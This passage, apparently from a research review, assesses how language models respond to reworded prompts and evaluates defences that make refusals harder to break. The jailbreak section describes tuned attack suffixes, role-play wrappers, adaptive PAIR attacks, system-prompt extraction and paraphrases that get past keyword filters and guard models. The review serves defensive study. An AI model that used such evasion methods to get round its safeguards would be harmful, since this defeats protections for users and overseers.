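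Gan and Ng had no list of rules, so they used their paraphrase generator to write 25,000 new training questions, which no person checked. They made a second batch of 25,000 for their adversarial test. A program found sentences in each passage that contained a name or date of the same type as the correct answer, and the generator then worked phrases from those sentences into the question. This imitated the way Gan and Ng had written their 56 adversarial questions by hand.

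They retrained each model on the original data plus one batch, and tested it on the matching set of paraphrases. The last column gives F1 on SQuAD's ordinary questions before retraining, after the first batch and after the second:

| Model | Ordinary paraphrases, before / after | Adversarial paraphrases, before / after | SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.63 / 88.62 | 63.18 / 73.85 | 91.00 / 90.88 / 90.49 |
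| DrQA | 74.25 / 75.00 | 48.94 / 49.86 | 78.38 / 77.86 / 77.45 |
| BiDAF | 73.51 / 75.94 | 38.30 / 47.49 | 77.46 / 77.10 / 76.19 |

On the ordinary paraphrases, BERT recovered about a third of what it had lost to rewording, and BiDAF nearly three quarters. On the adversarial ones, BERT recovered about 40%, BiDAF about 20% and DrQA almost nothing. BERT gained seven exact matches on the 56 adversarial questions, BiDAF five and DrQA one, so the differences between the models are uncertain. Gan and Ng don't explain why DrQA gained so little.

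Accuracy on SQuAD's own questions fell by about half a point of F1 or less after the first batch, and by 0.5 to 1.3 points after the second. The second batch was probably noisier, since Gan and Ng accepted paraphrases with a similarity score above 0.83, compared with 0.9 for the first. Many invalid paraphrases had passed even the 0.95 threshold they used for their test set.

An invalid paraphrase in the training data pairs a changed question with the old answer, which can teach the model overstability. Gan and Ng didn't test for this. The small drop on SQuAD's own questions doesn't rule it out, because a test for overstability needs pairs of similar questions with different answers.

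Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, tested whether practice with some wordings helps with others. They used models that perform several language tasks, each of which the user requests with a fixed question, such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" Crowdworkers paraphrased these questions. After a manual review, Hudson and Al Moubayed had 100 paraphrases for each of seven tasks, and they used 70% of them for training and 30% for testing. The table gives results on four tasks for a model called MQAN, before and after training on the paraphrases:

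| Task | Fixed wording | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 86.4 / 86.2 | 23.4 / 84.6 |
| Entailment | 69.2 / 71.0 | 43.4 / 69.9 |
| Summarising news | 24.6 / 24.6 | 8.4 / 22.5 |
| Translating into German | 13.7 / 15.9 | 2.8 / 14.4 |

(The first two rows give accuracy, and the other two measure overlap with text written by people.)

Before this training, MQAN did worse on the new wordings than random guessing between "positive" and "negative", which would score about 50%. It had apparently learned to recognise one fixed sentence as the signal for a task. Training on varied wordings removed most of the problem without hurting performance on the original ones. But these were new wordings of familiar tasks, so the model needed to generalise far less than it would for an unfamiliar question.

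Hudson and Al Moubayed also tried teaching the model about paraphrases in general, by keeping the fixed questions and adding a separate task of either detecting or writing paraphrases. The model learned the extra task, but the benefits elsewhere were inconsistent. Training on writing paraphrases raised accuracy on the new positive-or-negative wordings from 23.4% to 72.7% but left entailment accuracy at 42.6%. Training on detecting them cut entailment accuracy to 16.1%. They conclude that knowledge about paraphrasing did not transfer. A model may recognise that two questions mean the same thing and still answer them differently.

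### Rewarding agreement between wordings

Retraining on paraphrases requires a correct answer for every question. Consistency training doesn't. It takes two wordings x and x′ and adjusts the model to reduce

D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)),

where P(· | x) is the probability the model gives to each possible response, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. D is zero when they are identical.

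This expression does not include the correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under two wordings and gives the same wrong answer under three others. If training moves all five to the majority answer, the model becomes perfectly consistent but loses its two correct answers. If three of the five had been correct, the same training would have corrected the other two. Consistency training is therefore safest on questions the model already answers correctly under most wordings.

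A flip test on the retrained model could miss the damage, because a question it now always gets wrong simply drops out.

Cao and colleagues applied a version of this method, called swarm distillation, to the Llama-2 models. They took 10,000 prompts, generated paraphrases of each, and trained the model to respond to one wording as it had responded to another. They had no correct answers to tell them when to stop. Instead they tracked how much the log probability of the same response varied between wordings, and stopped when this variation began to grow. The table gives win-rates on RobustAlpacaEval before and after:

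| Model | Average | Worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.52 / 19.31 | 5.42 / 3.89 | 13.32 / 12.72 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 23.97 / 22.09 | 4.83 / 5.99 | 16.25 / 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.18 / 26.44 | 9.38 / 7.99 | 15.61 / 14.83 |

All three models varied less between wordings, but their average scores fell, and only the 13B model's worst score improved. The 70B model's standard deviation fell by 5% while its average fell by 9%, so it became slightly less steady relative to its average. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own responses, which may have been worse than their original training data.

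Fu and Barez found a similar trade-off with Llama-3-8B. Consistency training raised its worst-case win-rate from 1.44 to 3.09, but lowered its average win-rate from 15.39 to 11.64 and its score on the original wordings from 15.06 to 10.78. Its average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed, from 59.86% to 60.15%, so the decline was in the quality of its open-ended responses.

Where correct answers are available, a developer can include them and use agreement only as an extra term:

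total loss = L(x, y) + L(x′, y) + β · D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)).

Here L is the penalty for giving the correct answer y a low probability, and β sets how much agreement matters. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both wordings now incurs a penalty for each.

### RoParQ

In *RoParQ*, from November 2025, Minjoon Choi also trained models on correct answers, but told them to write a paraphrase and check their answer against it. The training and test questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge and mathematics. Choi selected them in four steps:

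1. Filters removed questions that came with a passage, had fewer than ten words or ran to more than three sentences.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase, which made three wordings per question.
3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time.
4. A wording passed if all eight answers were correct. Choi kept the question if one or two of its three wordings passed.

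This left 10,274 of 31,610 questions, about a third. The selection isn't purely about wording, because one wrong answer on one order of the options could be enough to keep a question. This happened if Llama got eight, eight and seven answers right on the three wordings.

The paraphrasing models saw the correct answer, so their paraphrases could have included hints, but there is little sign of this. Before the selection, Llama scored 78.5% on the original knowledge questions and 77.0% and 79.2% on the two sets of paraphrases. On mathematics it scored 59.7% on the originals and 53.8% and 58.2% on the paraphrases.

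To measure steadiness, Choi calculated a model's accuracy on each wording of a question and took the standard deviation of the three figures. The overall measure, XParaCon (for cross-paraphrase consistency), is

XParaCon = −log₂(mean standard deviation over all questions).

A higher score means a steadier model, and each increase of 1 means the average standard deviation has halved. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.186 on the knowledge questions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The 70B version scored 3.219, or 11 points.

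Choi then fine-tuned three small models, meaning that they received some further training, on 70% of the selected questions. The instructions told the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and use it to verify that the same option was still correct. The table gives results on held-out questions before and after, with XParaCon converted back into a standard deviation in percentage points:

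| Model | Knowledge, accuracy | Knowledge, deviation | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% / 79.8% | 22.0 / 16.2 | 73.8% / 68.5% | 26.4 / 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% / 73.5% | 15.8 / 13.8 | 34.4% / 40.5% | 15.1 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% / 82.1% | 13.9 / 13.2 | 94.2% / 95.1% | 4.5 / 3.5 |

The models became steadier in five of the six comparisons. For example, Llama's XParaCon on knowledge questions rose from 2.186 to 2.629. But on mathematics, Llama's accuracy fell by 5.3 points even though it became steadier, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less steady.

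Llama's gains are by far the largest in percentage points, but the selection of questions probably explains some of them. Choi kept exactly the questions that Llama had answered inconsistently before the training. Almost any change to the model would move some of its errors to questions outside the test, so Llama would look steadier even if the training had taught it nothing about paraphrases. The results for Mistral and Qwen don't have this problem, and their improvements are much smaller.

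In the test, the fine-tuned models were also prompted to write a paraphrase before answering, while the untrained models were prompted only for an answer and brief reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the prompt rather than the fine-tuning. Testing the untrained models with the same paraphrasing prompt would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear whether the models carried out the check. On knowledge questions, they had to give a paraphrase, then the answer, then the reasoning. Because they answered only once, their responses don't show whether they compared their answers to two wordings.

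Choi concludes that fine-tuning can make small models about as consistent as much larger ones. On the knowledge questions, however, none of the three small models matched the larger model from its own family. On mathematics, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored higher than Qwen3-30B, with an XParaCon of 4.856 against 4.034, but it was already ahead before fine-tuning, at 4.489.

### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

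Written paraphrases cover only the wordings that a person or program has produced. Fu and Barez tried to avoid this limit by changing the model's hidden states instead of the text. They had found that the worst paraphrases tended to have hidden states farther from those of the original prompt. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), therefore searches for a distant hidden state that still seems to represent the same request, and trains the model to respond well from that state.

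Let h be the model's hidden states for a prompt after a chosen layer, and y a good response to that prompt. A latent perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to h before the remaining layers run. Let J₀ be the model's loss on y without the perturbation, and J_δ the loss with it. The loss is low when the model gives y a high probability.

The inner loop of the method leaves the model's weights alone and searches for the largest perturbation that hardly changes this loss:

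maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε.

Fu and Barez reason that a paraphrase with the same meaning shouldn't make the good response much less probable. They replace the condition SemEq(x, x′) = 1 with a limit ε on the change in loss.

They turn the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets how much it costs to break the limit:

ℒ(δ, λ) = −‖δ‖ + λ(|J_δ − J₀| − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

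The search lowers ℒ by changing δ and raises it by changing λ. If the perturbation breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ makes the violation more expensive. If there is room to spare, the bracket is negative, λ shrinks, and δ is freer to grow. The program alternates between two updates, with step sizes η and α:

δ ← δ − η∇ℒ

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_δ − J₀ − ε)

Working with log λ keeps λ positive. When the perturbation has raised the loss, the first update moves δ in the direction

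δ/‖δ‖ − λ∇J_δ.

The first part pushes the perturbation outwards. The second pulls it back from the direction in which the loss rises fastest, more strongly as λ grows. Suppose J₀ is 1.20 and ε is 0.05, which puts the limit at 1.25. λ rises if the perturbation's loss is 1.30, which is 0.05 over the limit, and falls if the loss is 1.22, which is 0.03 under it.

The outer loop then holds δ fixed and changes the model's weights θ to

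minimise J_δ.

The program repeats this for each prompt it selects for adversarial training, and uses the other prompts for ordinary fine-tuning.

Latent adversarial training, an older method that developers also use against jailbreaks, does roughly the reverse of LAP in its inner loop. It searches for the most damaging perturbation δ within a size limit, while LAP searches for the largest δ within a limit on damage.

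That cap is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose. A damaging paraphrase makes a good response less likely, which usually means a higher loss. The inner loop rejects perturbations that raise the loss by more than ε, so it excludes the ones most like the worst wordings. Training on distant but harmless perturbations might still enlarge the region in which the model behaves well, though only experiments can show whether it does.

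The inner loop's limit, ε, also seems to have made little difference. Fu and Barez tried values from 0.01 to 0.10, and the perturbation grew at about the same rate with each. Over eight steps, λ stayed between about 0.096 and 0.104, and the perturbation's size stayed below about 0.35. The distances they had measured between real paraphrases ran from about 10 to 35. Those distances came from a different model, Llama-2-13B-chat, so the two scales may not match, but the gap raises doubts about whether the perturbations were large enough to imitate a paraphrase.

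The table compares LAP with other training methods on RobustAlpacaEval:

| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44 | 15.39 | 0.01 | 12.62 |
| With added paraphrases | 1.77 | 13.75 | 1.64 | 12.38 |
| Consistency training | 3.09 | 11.64 | 1.00 | 10.50 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.04 | 14.98 | 1.38 | 12.06 |
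| LAP | 1.99 | 15.48 | 1.59 | 14.05 |

LAP has the best average score for both models, but it doesn't have the best worst-case score for either. Its average over six multiple-choice benchmarks was within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning's, so it didn't reduce the models' knowledge much.

Llama's worst-case score rose only slightly, from 1.44 to 1.99. The benchmark has 100 requests, so a single request whose worst response went from a certain loss to an even match would account for nearly all of the gain. The models also generated their responses with random sampling, and Fu and Barez give no error bars for these scores.

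LAP's biggest improvement, from 0.04 to 4.01, was with Llama-2-13B on only 40 requests. Three of the other methods scored exactly 2.50 there, the score a model would get if it clearly won with its worst wording on one request and clearly lost on the other 39. LAP's lead over these methods equals about 0.6 of a clear win on one request.

Another reason for caution is that Fu and Barez report two different sets of scores for LAP on the same model, Llama-3-8B, and the same benchmark. In the main comparison, LAP's worst-case score is 1.99 and its average is 15.48. In a second experiment, they removed parts of LAP one at a time to see which mattered, and there they report 4.98 and 17.94 for the complete method. The March 2025 preprint and the November 2025 conference paper both contain the two sets of figures without explaining the difference, which is more than five times the gain over ordinary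 fine-tuning. If the difference comes from chance, the main comparison can't show that LAP helped, and if it comes from different settings, readers need to know which ones.

Taken by itself, the second experiment supports limiting the loss, since the worst-case score fell from 4.98 to 1.56 without the limit. It also shows how much ordinary fine-tuning contributes, because adversarial training alone gave a worst-case score of 0.30 and an average of 11.42.

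Fu and Barez also put Llama-3-8B through preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated responses. With LAP, the model's average win-rate was 31.53, against 24.61 without it. Its worst-case score was only slightly higher (5.12 against 4.83), and the gap between its best and worst wordings was about ten points wider. If this result holds up, LAP made the responses better on average but not steadier.

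### Asking the model to improve the prompt

People who use a model through a company's servers can't retrain it, but they could have it rewrite each prompt in a form that suits it better and then respond to that version.

This method lowered scores in Cao and colleagues' tests. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win-rate fell from 29.18 to 15.65, and its worst-case score fell from 9.38 to 1.02. The averages of the 7B and 13B models also fell by about half. Fu and Barez found a similar result with newer small models, with Llama-3-8B's average falling from 15.39 to 6.74.

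When Cao and colleagues asked the Llama-2 models which of two wordings would work better, the answers were close to random guesses, so there was little reason to expect the model to choose well. A rewrite can also drop a requirement, such as a length limit, which makes the response worse even if the new prompt is fluent.

The rewriting also made the 70B model's scores vary more across paraphrases, with the standard deviation rising from 15.61 to 17.33. If every paraphrase of a request had led to the same rewritten prompt, the scores would have become more even. The model's best score stayed fairly high, at 49.80, so some of the rewrites did work.

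### Combining predictions from several wordings

Cao and colleagues had more success when they gave the model all eleven wordings at once. They call this voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. For a set X of wordings, the probability of the next token yᵢ is

P(yᵢ | X, earlier tokens) = mean over x in X of P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

The program runs the model on every wording, averages the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the response, and repeats. Suppose three wordings give "Paris" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and "Lyon" the rest. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the program picks "Paris", even though the third wording alone would have produced "Lyon".

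The results on RobustAlpacaEval were:

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | All wordings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 22.35 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 17.26 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 31.36 |

For the 70B model, the worst-case score rises from 9.38 to 31.36, but the comparison overstates the method's benefit. The program used the same eleven wordings regardless of which one the user was assumed to have typed, so it produced only one response per request. This design makes the worst, best and average scores equal for any model, however sensitive to wording.

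In practice, a user types one wording and the system has to generate the other ten. Starting from a different wording would produce different paraphrases, and so perhaps a different response. To test this, researchers could generate ten new paraphrases from each of the eleven wordings and compare the eleven combined responses. They would also have to leave out the human corrections that Cao and colleagues made to their paraphrases.

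The combined score measures the quality of the response. It is higher than the average score of the separate wordings for the 7B and 70B models, but well below it for the 13B model. For all three models it is lower than the score on the original wording, so a user who typed the original request would have got a slightly better response without the method, or a much better one with the 13B model. Combining wordings is most useful for a user who would otherwise have typed a bad one.

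Cao and colleagues say the method requires a "several-fold increase" in computing. The system has to generate the paraphrases, and the model has to process eleven prompts for every token of the response. Running the prompts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing. Like SECA, the method also needs token probabilities.

An average can give some wordings more weight than others. Gan and Ng describe a 2017 system in which a neural network scored each paraphrase, and paraphrases with better scores counted for more in the final answer. This could limit the damage from a bad paraphrase if the scores are reliable.

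For questions with short answers, a system can take the most common answer, which doesn't require probabilities. If each of five wordings independently has an 80% chance of a correct answer, the majority will be correct about 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, and the wrong answers all agree, the majority will be correct only about 32% of the time. Voting has the same weakness as consistency training, since it strengthens whichever answer the model already tends to produce.

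The gain might also come from voting alone, since a model that answers with some randomness could benefit from a vote over repeated answers to the same wording. Fu and Barez tried something similar with open-ended requests, having the model write four responses to one prompt and then choose the one most consistent with the others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered Llama-3-8B's worst-case score from 1.44 to 1.01 and raised Mistral-7B's from 0.01 to 1.85, while both models' average scores fell slightly. A fair test of voting across wordings would compare it with voting over the same number of answers to a single wording.

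### Disagreement as a reason not to answer

A system that already runs several wordings of a question can also check how much the answers agree. If they conflict, it could decline to answer, warn the user or pass the question to a person.

Withholding answers that change between wordings improves accuracy only if wrong answers change more often than right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its answers conflict on 10 of those 80 and on 14 of the 20 it gets wrong. Withholding the conflicting answers leaves 70 right and 6 wrong, which raises accuracy on the questions it answers from 80% to 92%. Now suppose the errors come from a misconception that the model repeats under almost any wording, so its answers conflict on only 4 of the 20 questions it gets wrong. That leaves 70 right answers and 16 wrong ones, an accuracy of 81%, so the model has withheld 10 right answers for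 almost no benefit.

A rule that accepts an answer only when all the wordings agree can withhold many right answers. In recent experiments by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with reasoning got 95.4% of the original school mathematics problems right, but only 71.1% right under every wording. The rule would therefore have withheld a right answer on at least 24% of the problems. Only 4.6% of the original answers were wrong, so even if the rule had caught every error, it would have withheld at least five right answers for each error it avoided. On the harder mathematics set, where the model got all the original problems right, the rule would have withheld some right answers and prevented no errors.

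On simple factual questions, a strict rule would also have withheld 26.0% of GPT-5's correct first answers, because at least one of Yu and colleagues' five paraphrases led the model to a wrong answer. Those paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so ordinary ones would probably produce less disagreement. Yu and colleagues tested only questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, so their results don't show how many of its wrong answers the same rule would have caught.

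A looser rule, such as requiring four of six answers to agree, would withhold fewer right answers but let more errors through. To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know what share of questions the system still answers at each candidate threshold and how accurate those answers are.

Flip rates can't supply these figures because they record only whether each answer was right. If a model gives three different wrong cities under three wordings, all three are marked wrong and no flip is counted, even though the disagreement strongly suggests that the model lacks the right answer. A deployed system has no answer key, so it has to compare the answers with one another. For open-ended responses, it also has to decide whether two differently worded responses mean the same thing, which again raises the problem of judging equivalence.

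A paraphrase may have changed the question, or the original may have been ambiguous, so conflicting answers don't always mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Consistency training could make disagreement between a model's answers to different wordings a weaker sign of error. If the model learns to give the same wrong answer to every wording, disagreement will no longer reveal the mistake. Developers who plan to use disagreement as a warning should therefore measure how often the model's wrong answers conflict across wordings, both before and after the training.

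## What keeps refusals steady, and do defences carry over?

Developers can make refusals harder to break by training the model, by changing the text it reads, or by checking requests and responses with a separate program. Most of these defences have reduced the success of known jailbreaks in published tests, but some do much worse against plainly worded requests or attacks that adapt to them. There is little evidence that defences built for refusals also make ordinary answers steadier, or that defences built for ordinary answers make refusals steadier.

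| Protection | Where it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on varied wordings | The model's weights | Collecting examples and retraining |
| Latent adversarial training | The weights, through changes to the hidden states | A search for each training example |
| Rewriting or randomly varying the input | The prompt, before the model answers | Extra computing on every request, and sometimes worse answers |
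| Classifiers | The request or the response, outside the model | An extra check on every request, and wrongly blocked responses |

### Refusal training on varied wordings

A model that refuses harmful questions only in the wordings it was trained on needs training on other wordings. Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov (2025), in *Developing a Defence for Large Language Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on Llama-2-7B. They produced 8,623 training examples by having one language model reword harmful questions and another judge whether the responses were harmful. The reworded questions also got harmful responses from seven of ten other models, but all three Claude models tested resisted them.

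They then trained Llama-2-7B in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model, trained on human preferences, to score each response. The attack success rate was 70% before training, 39% after DPO and 24% after RLHF.

It isn't clear how far those gains would extend to new wordings. Alekseevskaia and colleagues measured them on the dataset they built and don't mention setting part of it aside for testing. They also didn't measure over-refusal, and a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

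The average score on 13 general benchmarks rose from 31% to 40% with DPO and to 38% with RLHF. But the original model scored only 26% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, so some of the improvement may come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read rather than from better knowledge.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used the model's own refusals as training data. Their study, from Google DeepMind, included a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first recorded the model's response y to a plain request, then trained it to give the same response when jailbreak text surrounded that request. If X is the set of altered prompts, the training minimises

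loss = −Σ over x in X of log P(y | x).

This is a form of consistency training, but unlike swarm distillation, it has a fixed reference, the plain request, which the model usually refuses. But if the model answers a harmful request in its plain form, this training will teach it to answer the disguised versions too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites research in which consistency training worsened forms of misalignment that a model already had.

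Irpan and colleagues report that the method made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. They chose their training settings by considering both how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it still answered harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would have done badly. Their jailbreaks put a request inside other text, such as a role-play, so the results don't show whether the training would help against simple rewording.

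### Training on altered hidden states

Latent adversarial training doesn't require anyone to write the jailbreaks. For a harmful request with hidden states h, it searches for a latent perturbation δ that makes a forbidden response y′ as likely as possible:

maximise P(y′ | h + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

It then holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal likely despite the perturbation. The size limit ε keeps the search close to the original request.

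Ideally, one perturbation stands in for many wordings that would push the model in the same direction. But some perturbations may not match any text a person could type, and a real jailbreak may move the hidden states further than ε allows. The inner search also adds computation to every training example. Fu and Barez note that researchers have also used the method against poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning.

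Irpan and colleagues tried a simpler method that needs no adversarial search. They trained the model so that its hidden states for a disguised request matched those for the plain one. This reduced jailbreaks less than training on the responses did. Training became unstable when they matched hidden states at every position in the prompt, so they matched them only on the words that both prompts shared at the end. Jailbreaks that add text at the end leave very little to match, but the method still gave some protection against them.

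### Rewriting or varying the input

Some jailbreaks add to the prompt a string of characters that a computer search has tuned to one model. The string often looks like nonsense and may stop working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, exploits this by making several copies of the prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and combining the model's responses.

Suppose an attack string works only if 20 particular characters stay intact, and the defence changes each character with a probability of 10%. The string will survive in about 12% of copies (0.9²⁰). If the system makes ten copies and answers only when the model answers at least six of them, the attack will succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

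A plainly phrased harmful request has no such weak point, because it still makes sense with a few wrong letters and an accurate paraphrase of it is still a harmful request. If the model has an independent 80% chance of wrongly answering each altered copy, it will answer at least six of the ten about 97% of the time. The vote then makes failure more likely, just as voting across wordings can make a wrong answer more likely in question answering.

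Addepalli and colleagues found that the SmoothLLM defence protected GPT-3.5 much better against three existing attacks than against naturally phrased harmful requests. It reduced the attacks' success rates from between 47% and 93% to 5% or less, but reduced the rate for natural requests only from 95% to 82%. For natural requests, an attempt counted as a success if any of about 1,000 wordings got through, so the 95% and 82% figures don't measure how often a single wording did.

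Rewriting can do more if it removes a request's disguise, because the model may then recognise what it should refuse. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, trained a small model to rewrite prompts this way. It first learned to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak, then learned by trial and error to produce prompts that led to refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones. In the full version, it also kept learning while in use.

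They compared it with older defences against attacks that revise a prompt after each failure, with limits ranging from 20 attempts to 100 rounds of revision or more. The table averages the attack success rates over four attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on Llama 3 70B. The last column measures how unlikely Llama 3 found good human answers to harmless questions, so lower is better:

| Defence | GPT-4o mini, attack success | Llama 3, attack success | Llama 3, perplexity |
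|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 7.4 |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-4 | 64% | 88% | 7.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 57% | 73% | 10.2 |
| Inferring the request from the model's response | 53% | 63% | 10.5 |
| Trained rewriter | 43% | 55% | 6.8 |
| Trained rewriter that keeps learning | 28% | 32% | 7.0 |

Ordinary paraphrasing hardly helped, as expected if it preserves the harmful meaning. The full rewriter did far better, but about three in ten attacks still succeeded. Kaneko and colleagues left the attack under test out of the rewriter's initial training data, which makes the result more convincing. They caution that entirely new kinds of attack might still defeat it, and that continual learning adds computation, which could be a problem for systems that must answer quickly.

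Perplexity doesn't measure over-refusal directly, and the way the rewriter learns could make over-refusal worse. Whenever the model refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely. This also reinforces wrongful refusals of harmless questions. On all three models tested, perplexity was slightly higher with continual learning than without it, though still lower than with no defence.

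### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block the unsafe ones. The simplest kind looks for phrases common in known jailbreaks.

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter of this kind with eight patterns. On a fixed set of 17 test prompts covering several kinds of attack, it seemed complete. It stopped every jailbreak and every attempt to extract the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Maiorano then assembled 60 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each:

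| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Extracting the system prompt | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The filter missed most of the larger set even before the rewording, so its perfect score on the first set was weak evidence of its coverage. Some further drop was almost inevitable because the paraphrasing model was told to avoid the original trigger words. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because they depend on only six blocked originals. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand for whether they kept the attacker's aim, and acknowledges that any that didn't would exaggerate the drop.

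The main targets were small programs that imitated an AI service without running a language model. Tests on them could show whether the filter reacted to a prompt, but not whether a real model would have produced anything harmful, so the block rates can't be converted into attack success rates.

Maiorano also put the filter in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got identical block rates. Maiorano interprets this as showing that the model's safety training added no measurable protection in this set-up. But the scoring counted a response as blocked only if it contained the filter's stock refusal phrase or the server returned one of two error codes, so it would have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently. Maiorano also didn't test Gemini without the filter, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of Gemini's safety training.

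The paper also concludes that usage limits, such as a cap on requests per second, resist paraphrasing. This is plausible because such limits don't depend on wording. But the paraphrase test doesn't support the claim, because once Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the limit, these controls blocked none of the originals or paraphrases.

More advanced classifiers, called guard models, are language models trained to judge safety. They can recognise harmful content without a fixed list of phrases, but they are sensitive to wording too. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The second refusal implies that the request was unsafe, so the two aren't perfectly equivalent, but both are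 harmless.

In one study, six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families scored model responses and paraphrases of them. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 36% to 75% of the responses that a guard model had first scored as clearly unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had scored as clearly safe. A change from unsafe to safe could let harmful text through, while the reverse would block a harmless response.

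Pinneri and Louizos also report an average rate of label changes for each guard model, from 28% to 51%. Each average weights clearly safe, clearly unsafe and ambiguous responses equally as groups, although the groups probably differed greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% for one model is possible only with more than 1,500 clearly safe responses, while rates of 75% and 60% could come from as few as four or five clearly unsafe ones. The averages probably overstate how often rewording would change the label of a typical response.

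To make the guard models steadier, the researchers trained each one to give all the paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the mean score as the target reduced label changes, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy, another case of a model becoming more consistent and less correct. Choosing a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest worked better. It cut the models' average rates of label changes to between 7% and 25%, and accuracy on responses labelled by people rose for five of the six models. Both ShieldGemma models were still less than 50% accurate, which is worse than random guessing.

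The benefits carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the rate among clearly unsafe responses fell from 58% to 37%. Among clearly safe responses, however, the rate rose from 6% to 10% for that model and from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian. The training could therefore make a system block more harmless responses in these styles.

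These results also affect how researchers measure other defences. Kaneko and colleagues' success rates in the table above come from Llama Guard's verdicts, so some of the successes and failures may depend on how the tested model phrased its response.

### Testing a defence after fixing it

Suppose a harmful request has 1,000 possible wordings, and 50 of them get past a model. Testers find five of the 50, and the developer trains the model to refuse exactly those five. Retesting with those five would give an attack success rate of 0%, but the other 45 would still work.

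A fair test therefore finalises the defence first, then searches for new wordings with the defence switched on. The search should make the same number of attempts against the defended and undefended models. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal should also be new, since a developer can train a model to accept a familiar list.

Two tests of SmoothLLM suggest how much it matters whether an attack can adapt to the defence. Addepalli and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR, in which an attacking model learns from its failures, from 71% to 5%. They describe only their own natural requests, not PAIR, as an attack adapted to such defences. Kaneko and colleagues ran PAIR against models that already had the defence, so the attacker could learn from the defended model's responses. PAIR's success rate fell only from 69% to 60% on GPT-4o mini, and from 98% to 73%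 on Llama 3. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

Training for steadier answers also needs to be tested against new attacks. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system coped with misleading sentences like those in its training data, but not with ones in a new position. Fu and Barez tested their models on RobustAlpacaEval's fixed list of paraphrases, so a new search might find more damaging wordings.

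### Do defences carry over?

The same training method can help against both adversarial paraphrases and jailbreaks, even if a model trained against one gets no better at handling the other. Most of the available evidence is about whether methods carry over.

Fu and Barez applied latent adversarial training to ordinary requests and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data:

| Model | Worst-case win-rate | Win-rate on original wordings | Accuracy on ARC's easier questions |
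|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44 → 2.04 | 15.06 → 10.97 | 80.3% → 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 → 1.38 | 7.85 → 11.02 | 78.3% → 76.9% |

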